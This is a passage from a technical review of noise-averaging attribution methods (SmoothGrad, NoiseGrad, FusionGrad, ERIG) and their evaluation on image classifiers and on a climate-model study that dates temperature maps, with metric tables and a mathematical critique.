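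ERIG was compared with IG, SmoothGrad and several other path methods on six ImageNet classifiers. IG used 200 steps, and SmoothGrad used 50 samples with 10% noise. SmoothGrad had the lowest score on all six networks in an insertion test, which restores pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the network's confidence. However, it located the object more accurately than IG on all six, measured by the overlap between the thresholded map and the object's mask. Tran and colleagues also found good localization but weak results in tests that change pixels.

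SmoothGrad did better in a second test by Myana and colleagues, which used FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds assembled from known parts. Because the parts are known, one can delete a beak or a wing cleanly and measure the effect on the output. The score compares this effect with the importance the map gives to each part, and 0.5 means no correlation. SmoothGrad scored 0.709 on VGG16 and 0.780 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.670 and 0.650 for IG. On ResNet-50, IG scored higher, with 0.590 to SmoothGrad's 0.545. SmoothGrad's poor results in the pixel tests may therefore be due as much to those tests as to its maps.

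Myana and colleagues also measure the speckle itself, using two methods for estimating noise in photographs. The simpler one applies a small filter to the map $A$:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{36 (H-2)(W-2)} \sum (A * S)^2, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width. The filter gives zero wherever the scores are constant or change at a steady rate, so what remains is mostly fine-grained variation. The squares of its entries sum to 36, and dividing by 36 therefore recovers the variance if the map consists of independent noise. The reported score, LINV-C, is $-\log_{10} \hat\sigma^2$, and a higher score means less noise. The second measure estimates the noise from small patches of the map and gives similar results.

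The experiment combining noise averaging with IG kept the total at 200 gradients per map, using ten noisy inputs with 20 steps each. The table compares this hybrid with each method alone. Relative instability is the largest relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the input, so it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

| Network | LINV-C: IG | LINV-C: IG with noise | LINV-C: SmoothGrad | Relative instability: IG | Relative instability: IG with noise | Relative instability: SmoothGrad |
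|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 6.59 | 8.27 | 10.14 | 30.3 | 141.1 | 102.3 |
| EfficientNet | 6.88 | 7.48 | 8.73 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 17.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 5.97 | 6.73 | 7.85 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 24.1 |
| ViT-Base | 7.22 | 7.75 | 9.26 | 20.6 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| EVA-02 | 7.57 | 8.22 | 9.60 | 134.2 | 21.3 | 16.8 |
| DeiT3 | 7.16 | 8.21 | 9.59 | 42.1 | 30.5 | 40.3 |

Adding input noise to IG improved LINV-C on all six networks, but the hybrid scored below SmoothGrad alone on each one. On relative instability, noise improved IG on the three transformers and made it worse on the other three networks. On plain max-sensitivity, the hybrid did better than IG on all six networks.

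These disagreements probably have to do with the scale of the attribution scores. The printed formulas for LINV-C and max-sensitivity do not rescale the maps, unlike the procedure of Yeh and colleagues. Both metrics improve if all the scores shrink, and dividing the scores by 10 raises LINV-C by 2. The hybrid's lead over IG in LINV-C is less than 2 on every network, so smaller scores alone could account for it.

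The same concern applies more strongly to ERIG, whose LINV-C scores lie between 16.8 and 20.7. If all the squared gradients are far below $\tau$, each of the $N$ features receives a share of approximately

$$\frac{1}{N} \left( 1 + \frac{g_i^2 - \overline{g^2}}{\tau} \right),$$

where $\overline{g^2}$ is the mean squared gradient. The differences between pixels then shrink in proportion to $1/\tau$, and multiplying $\tau$ by 10 raises LINV-C by 2 without changing the ranking of the pixels. Myana and colleagues did find that LINV-C rises steadily with $\tau$. ERIG's advantage on relative instability is smaller but still large, at 1.1 on ResNet101 compared with 12.5 for the next best method.

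They also combined ERIG with input noise and concluded that the two complement each other. LINV-C rose on all six networks, by 1.7 to 2.6, but relative instability worsened on four of them, rising from 4.9 to 38.0 on ViT-Base. The noisy version used only 20 steps per line instead of 200, so a less accurate integral may explain part of the worsening.

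## Later evaluations of NoiseGrad and FusionGrad

The most detailed later test of both methods comes from climate science. *Finding the right XAI method*, by Philine Bommer and four co-authors, compares attribution methods. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and, with revised experiments, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems* in 2024. Two of the co-authors, Anna Hedström and Marina Höhne, also co-wrote the NoiseGrad paper, so this isn't an independent replication. Favouritism is of little concern, though, because most of the results are unfavourable to noise averaging.

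### Dating temperature maps

Bommer and colleagues trained networks to identify the decade of a map of annual average air temperatures. They used 6,440 maps, each with 13,680 grid points, from 40 runs of a climate model. Each run covered 1920 to 2080 and began from slightly different conditions. They standardized the temperatures at each grid point, so each value is the number of standard deviations above or below that point's long-term average.

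One network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats the map as a list of numbers. The other was a small convolutional network (CNN) with one convolutional layer. The MLP reached a test accuracy of 67% and the CNN 71%, with 20 decades to choose from. Bommer and colleagues computed attribution maps for temperature maps that the networks had dated correctly, and scored 50 attribution maps per method. The standard errors they report cover variation between these 50 maps, but not between training runs.

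For SmoothGrad (SG), NoiseGrad (NG) and FusionGrad (FG), the base method was always the plain gradient. These are the noise settings, with input noise as a share of the range of all temperature values:

| Method | Noisy inputs | Noisy networks | Input noise, 2023 | Input noise, 2024 | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG | 150 | none | 50% | 25% | none |
| NG | none | 20 | none | none | 0.25 |
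| FG | 20 | 20 | 25% | 25% | 0.125 |

Integrated Gradients (IG) used an all-zero reference input in 2024, which here means a year with average temperatures everywhere.

The input noise was probably much stronger than these percentages suggest. With standard ImageNet preprocessing, pixels have a standard deviation of about 1, and 20% noise is about as large. Standardized temperatures also have a standard deviation of 1, but likely a wider range. If they run from $-4$ to 4, 25% noise has a standard deviation of 2, and 50% noise has a standard deviation of 4. SG would then have averaged gradients at temperature maps that look nothing like the data.

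In the 2024 version, Bommer and colleagues state that they set the noise for NG and FG so that accuracy fell by at most 5%. If they meant the accuracy-drop rule, which subtracts chance accuracy, the MLP's accuracy could fall from 67% to about 64%. This drop is smaller than the variation of 4 percentage points they found across 50 training runs. The weight noise is the same in both versions.

### Scores for the multilayer perceptron

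In their 2023 preprint, Bommer and colleagues report a score for every method, scaled relative to the best method so that higher is better in every row. They include a map of random numbers between 0 and 1 for comparison.

| Measure | Random map | Gradient | SG | NG | FG | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average sensitivity | 0.052 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Robustness, local Lipschitz estimate | 0.035 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.059 | 0.58 |
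| Faithfulness, ROAD | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Weight randomization | 0.0027 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.0091 |
| Class randomization | 0.0026 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Complexity, entropy | 0.914 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.986 |
| Complexity, sparseness | 0.492 | 0.768 | 0.749 | 0.821 | 0.770 | 0.950 |
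| Localization, top 10% of points | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Localization, relevance rank accuracy | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

For the 2024 version, Bommer and colleagues switched to a skill score borrowed from weather forecasting. If $q$ is a method's score on some measure and $q_r$ is the random map's, the skill is

$$1 - \frac{q}{q_r} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{q - q_r}{1 - q_r},$$

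depending on whether the best possible score is 0 or 1. A skill of 0 means no better than the random map, and a skill of 1 is perfect. The skill scores and the numbers in the table are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

In 2024, Bommer and colleagues compared two groups of methods. Gradient, SG, NG and FG measure how sensitive the output is to each input value. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), IG and the gradient multiplied by the input estimate how much each value contributes to the output. The study's main conclusion was that the sensitivity methods match the contribution methods on robustness, do worse on faithfulness and complexity, and do better on randomization.

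The first group includes the plain gradient, so one can learn little from this conclusion about what noise averaging adds. That requires comparing SG, NG and FG with the plain gradient.

### Two verdicts on robustness

In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, Bommer and colleagues list robustness as a strength of the contribution methods and a weakness of the sensitivity methods. A year later they found no such difference. For the MLP, every method had a robustness skill between 0.85 and 0.93.

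The 2023 scores can be roughly converted for comparison. A method's robustness score was the smallest change in any method's map divided by the change in its own map. Dividing the random map's score by another method's score therefore gives that method's change as a fraction of the change in a map redrawn at random each time. The result is 8 to 10% for the gradient and SG, and about 58% on both measures for NG and FG. These are estimates because the published numbers are averages of ratios. A skill of at least 0.85 means a change of at most 15%, so the gradient and SG scored about the same in both versions, while NG and FG improved greatly.

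Neither version explains this. Bommer and colleagues changed how they split and standardized the data between versions, but that should have affected the gradient too. In 2023 they attributed the poor scores to the variability of climate data, which they thought made methods that use perturbations more sensitive to further perturbation. That doesn't fit SG, which had the strongest input noise but was as robust as the gradient.

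Sampling error is a more plausible explanation. SG averaged 150 maps, which reduces the random error to about 8% of the standard deviation between single maps. NG averaged only 20, which leaves 22%. FG averaged 400 maps, but they shared 20 networks, so the error from the networks was no smaller than with 20 maps. If each averaged map used new noise draws, NG and FG maps would have differed noticeably even for identical inputs. The test added only slight noise to the inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so sampling error could easily have caused most of the difference between maps. Reusing the same noise draws in the revised experiments would have removed most of this error, though Bommer and colleagues do not say that they did this.

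One could check this by computing the NoiseGrad map twice for the same input. If the two maps differ as much as maps for slightly different inputs do, the robustness score measures the number of samples.

The two kinds of noise differed more clearly in their effects on the CNN. In 2024, Bommer and colleagues found that SG and FG, which both add noise to the input, were more robust than the plain gradient on this network, while NG, which adds noise only to the weights, was less robust. FG also beat two of the contribution methods.

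### A guarantee for input noise that weight noise lacks

Mathematics gives a reason to expect this pattern. Suppose the gradient of the averaged model $\bar f$ never exceeds $L$ in length. FG with unlimited samples is SG applied to $\bar f$, so SG's $1/\sigma$ bound on how quickly a map can change carries over:

$$\lVert E_{\mathrm{FG}}(x) - E_{\mathrm{FG}}(y) \rVert \le 0.80 \, \frac{L}{\sigma_{\mathrm{SG}}} \, \lVert x - y \rVert .$$

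The constant 0.80 is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Doubling the input noise halves the bound, whatever the network looks like inside.

No such bound can hold for NG on every network, because the averaged map of a neuron without a bias, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, still jumps at $x = 0$.

With a bias, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$ switches on at $x = -b/w$. Noise on both the weight and the bias typically moves this point by about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}\,|b/w|$, and the averaged map rises gradually over that distance. For $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}} = 0.25$, the distance is about 0.35 when $b/w = 1$ and 0.0035 when $b/w = 0.01$. A guarantee for weight noise would therefore need conditions on the network's weights and biases. None of the proofs discussed in earlier sections provides such a guarantee.

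Even for FG, the bound concerns the expected map. With 20 noisy networks and 20 noisy inputs, sampling error comes on top.

### Faithfulness and multiplication by the input

In the 2023 climate preprint by Bommer and colleagues, faithfulness correlation ranks the sensitivity methods in the reverse order of the original experiments on digits. The gradient scores highest at 0.77, followed by SmoothGrad at 0.67, NoiseGrad at 0.51 and FusionGrad at 0.35, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. The order is the same for the CNN.

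The sign of the correlation makes this apparent contradiction hard to interpret. Bommer and colleagues reported negative correlations for the sensitivity methods in 2024. They explain that the effect of masking a grid point depends on the difference between its actual value and the masking value, a difference that a sensitivity map does not include.

A linear model illustrates the problem. Let the output be $\sum_i w_i x_i$, so the gradient map is $w$. The study drew masking values between 0 and 1, so take 0.5 for all of them. In a year when every grid point is at its long-term average of 0, masking the points in a set $S$ lowers the output by

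$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i (0 - 0.5) = -0.5 \sum_{i \in S} w_i .$$

The correlation with the map's total over $S$ is $-1$. In a warm year when every point is at 1, the same formula gives $+0.5 \sum_{i \in S} w_i$, and the correlation is $+1$. The measure therefore gives the gradient the worst possible score in one year and the best in the other, although the gradient describes the model perfectly in both.

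The positive scores in the first preprint may therefore come from ignoring the sign of the correlations. The random map has an expected correlation of zero, yet it scored $0.14 \pm 0.02$. With 50 masks per map, chance correlations have an average absolute value of about 0.11, so ignoring the sign would produce a positive score of this order. If that happened, the gradient's 0.77 could include strongly negative correlations counted as positive, and the ranking of the four methods would mean little. Each mask also covered only 40 grid points, or 0.3% of the map.

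The other faithfulness measure, ROAD, avoids the correlation's sign problem. It replaces the highest-scoring points, from 1% up to 50% of the map, with values estimated from their surroundings plus some noise, and records how often the network still predicts the same decade. With a good map, the predictions should change early, which gives a small area under the curve.

When converted in the same way as the robustness scores, the area for IG is about 42% smaller than for a random ranking. It is about 12% smaller for the gradient, 11% for SG, and 5% for NG and FG. NG and FG can't be distinguished from the random map within the standard errors. They also aren't clearly worse than the gradient, because those differences are close to the standard errors too.

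IG's advantage comes mostly from multiplying by the input, which has nothing to do with noise. For the model $3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(0.1, 2)$, the gradient is $(3, 1)$, which ranks the first feature higher. But setting each feature to 0 on its own lowers the output by 0.3 and 2 respectively, and multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly $(0.3, 2)$. Tests that remove features therefore favour methods that include the input, and Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity methods are inherently less faithful in this sense.

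A fair comparison would have given the noisy methods the same factor. For NG this takes no extra gradients, because the input is the same in every copy:

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} x \odot \nabla_x f(x; W^{(i)}) = x \odot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_x f(x; W^{(i)}).$$

Multiplying the finished NG map by the temperatures gives the map that NG would produce with gradient times input as its base method. Bommer and colleagues tested neither this version nor NG with IG, so their comparison of IG and NG is largely between two base methods.

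They point out that the factor also has a drawback, because it always gives a grid point at its long-term average a score of 0, like a black pixel in an IG map. This could hide the most important evidence in a year that is unusual because some region failed to warm.

### Randomization

For the parameter randomization test, the 2024 version compares each method with a map that never changes. Such a map has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the skill is 1 minus the correlation between the maps before and after randomization. Bommer and colleagues report skills from 0.58 to 0.99, or correlations from 0.42 down to 0.01. The sensitivity methods did better than the contribution methods on both networks.

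Most of this advantage exists without noise averaging. For the MLP in 2023, the gradient scored 0.53, SG 0.52, NG 0.60 and FG 0.40. On the CNN, Bommer and colleagues ranked FG first, SG and NG joint second, and the gradient third. Weight noise alone thus gives at most a small improvement, and the results for FG depend on the network.

The effect is larger for class randomization, which compares the map for the predicted decade with the map for a different decade. FG scored 0.86, NG 0.38 and the gradient 0.022. In 2024 the differences were much smaller, but FG's improvement still exceeded the standard error. Bommer and colleagues suggest that noisy weights smooth the decision boundaries and make the differences between classes clearer.

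Sampling error could produce the same result. A method that returned new random numbers every time would do extremely well in both randomization tests, because its maps would never resemble each other. This is why Bommer and colleagues used a fixed random map for comparison in these tests, although they redrew it in the robustness tests. If NG and FG maps varied a lot between runs in 2023, that would explain both their poor robustness and their excellent class randomization scores. It wouldn't explain FG's lower score for weight randomization, so something else must also be involved.

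The first preprint suggests NG as a way to improve randomization while losing only one rank in robustness and faithfulness. On the MLP, however, NG ranks two places below the gradient on faithfulness. The ranks also don't show the size of the loss in robustness, where the score drops from 0.45 to 0.06. In 2024, Bommer and colleagues preferred a version of LRP for this task and recommended adding a sensitivity method such as SG for a second view.

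### Sparseness and the North Atlantic

Bommer and colleagues list complexity as a weakness of the sensitivity methods, but adding weight noise improved it slightly. A map of uniform random numbers has a Gini index of 1/3, so the methods' Gini indices can be estimated from the table. They are about 0.52 for the gradient, 0.51 for SmoothGrad, 0.52 for FusionGrad, 0.56 for NoiseGrad and 0.64 for Integrated Gradients. In 2024, Bommer and colleagues again found small improvements for NoiseGrad and FusionGrad.

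In the original experiments, all three kinds of noise had made gradient maps less sparse. The results may differ because Bykov and colleagues used absolute values, while the climate study kept the sign, which allows contributions of opposite sign to cancel.

To test localization, Bommer and colleagues used a box in the North Atlantic, where a patch of ocean cools while the rest of the world warms. FG did best on the MLP in 2023, with a relevance rank accuracy of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for IG and 0.53 for the gradient. It also did best on the CNN in both versions. This agrees with the original finding that FG localizes well. NG was less consistent, scoring below the gradient in 2023 but best of the sensitivity methods on the MLP in 2024.

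All methods had low localization skill in the 2024 evaluation, at most 0.33 in the comparison of the two networks. Bommer and colleagues suspect that they chose the wrong size or location for the box. The measure also limits the score, because it is the fraction of the top 10% of grid points (1,368 points) that lie inside the box, and the box contains only about 600 points. Even a map that ranked all of these points at the top would score only about 0.4.

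It isn't clear that a good map should do so. An earlier climate study with the same task had used LRP to identify the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia as important regions. A map that correctly highlighted all three would lose points for the two outside the box. Evaluating LRP on a region found with LRP also gives that method an advantage.

### Why noise may help less here

The difference from the original image experiments is probably due in part to network depth. The climate CNN has one convolutional layer and one dense layer before its output, while the main digit experiments used a ResNet-9. The correlation between gradients at typical inputs is still about $1/4$ in an untrained two-layer network, according to the formula of Balduzzi and colleagues. If a shallow network's gradient contains little speckle, averaging has little to remove and mostly adds sampling error.

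The decade classes are also less distinct than digits such as 3 and 8, because the climate warms gradually and a map from 2039 looks much like one from 2040. Bommer and colleagues argue that noise may push a map into a neighbouring decade, so that averaging removes evidence for the correct one. This is hard to reconcile with their other suggestion, that weight noise makes the differences between decades clearer.

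If noise averaging works by collecting gradients near decision boundaries, it should also help little when the classes are close together. The networks misdate about a third of the test maps, so many maps must lie close to a boundary, where even the plain gradient would already be close to the steep region. The kernel-smoothing explanation predicts little benefit too, because a shallow network has less speckle. The climate results therefore fit both explanations.

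Bommer and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the low signal-to-noise ratio of climate data. They could have tested this directly, because their dataset contains 40 simulations of every year that differ only through the chaotic variability of the weather. They say a good map should be stable across these simulations, but they measured stability with artificial noise that varies independently from point to point. Comparing the NG, SG and gradient maps across the 40 simulations of the same year would have shown whether averaging helps against the variability that climate researchers care about.

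### How far others have repeated the results

Zhou and colleagues, who are outside this group of researchers, ran SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad with five smoothing kernels on ImageNet classifiers. They reported long running times and invalid values, which support the practical objections to weight noise.

There seem to be no published tests of NG or FG on transformers, text or time series. Tran and colleagues and Myana and colleagues both included vision transformers in their experiments with input noise. The weight-noise level would have to be tuned again for transformers. Their attention scores multiply the outputs of two weight matrices and then pass through an exponential function, so the same relative noise could disturb them much more than it disturbs a convolutional layer.

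A test on text would be most useful, because Akita and colleagues object to adding input noise to discrete data. A comparison on a language model could show whether NG has the same advantage on text that they found for dropout on molecules.
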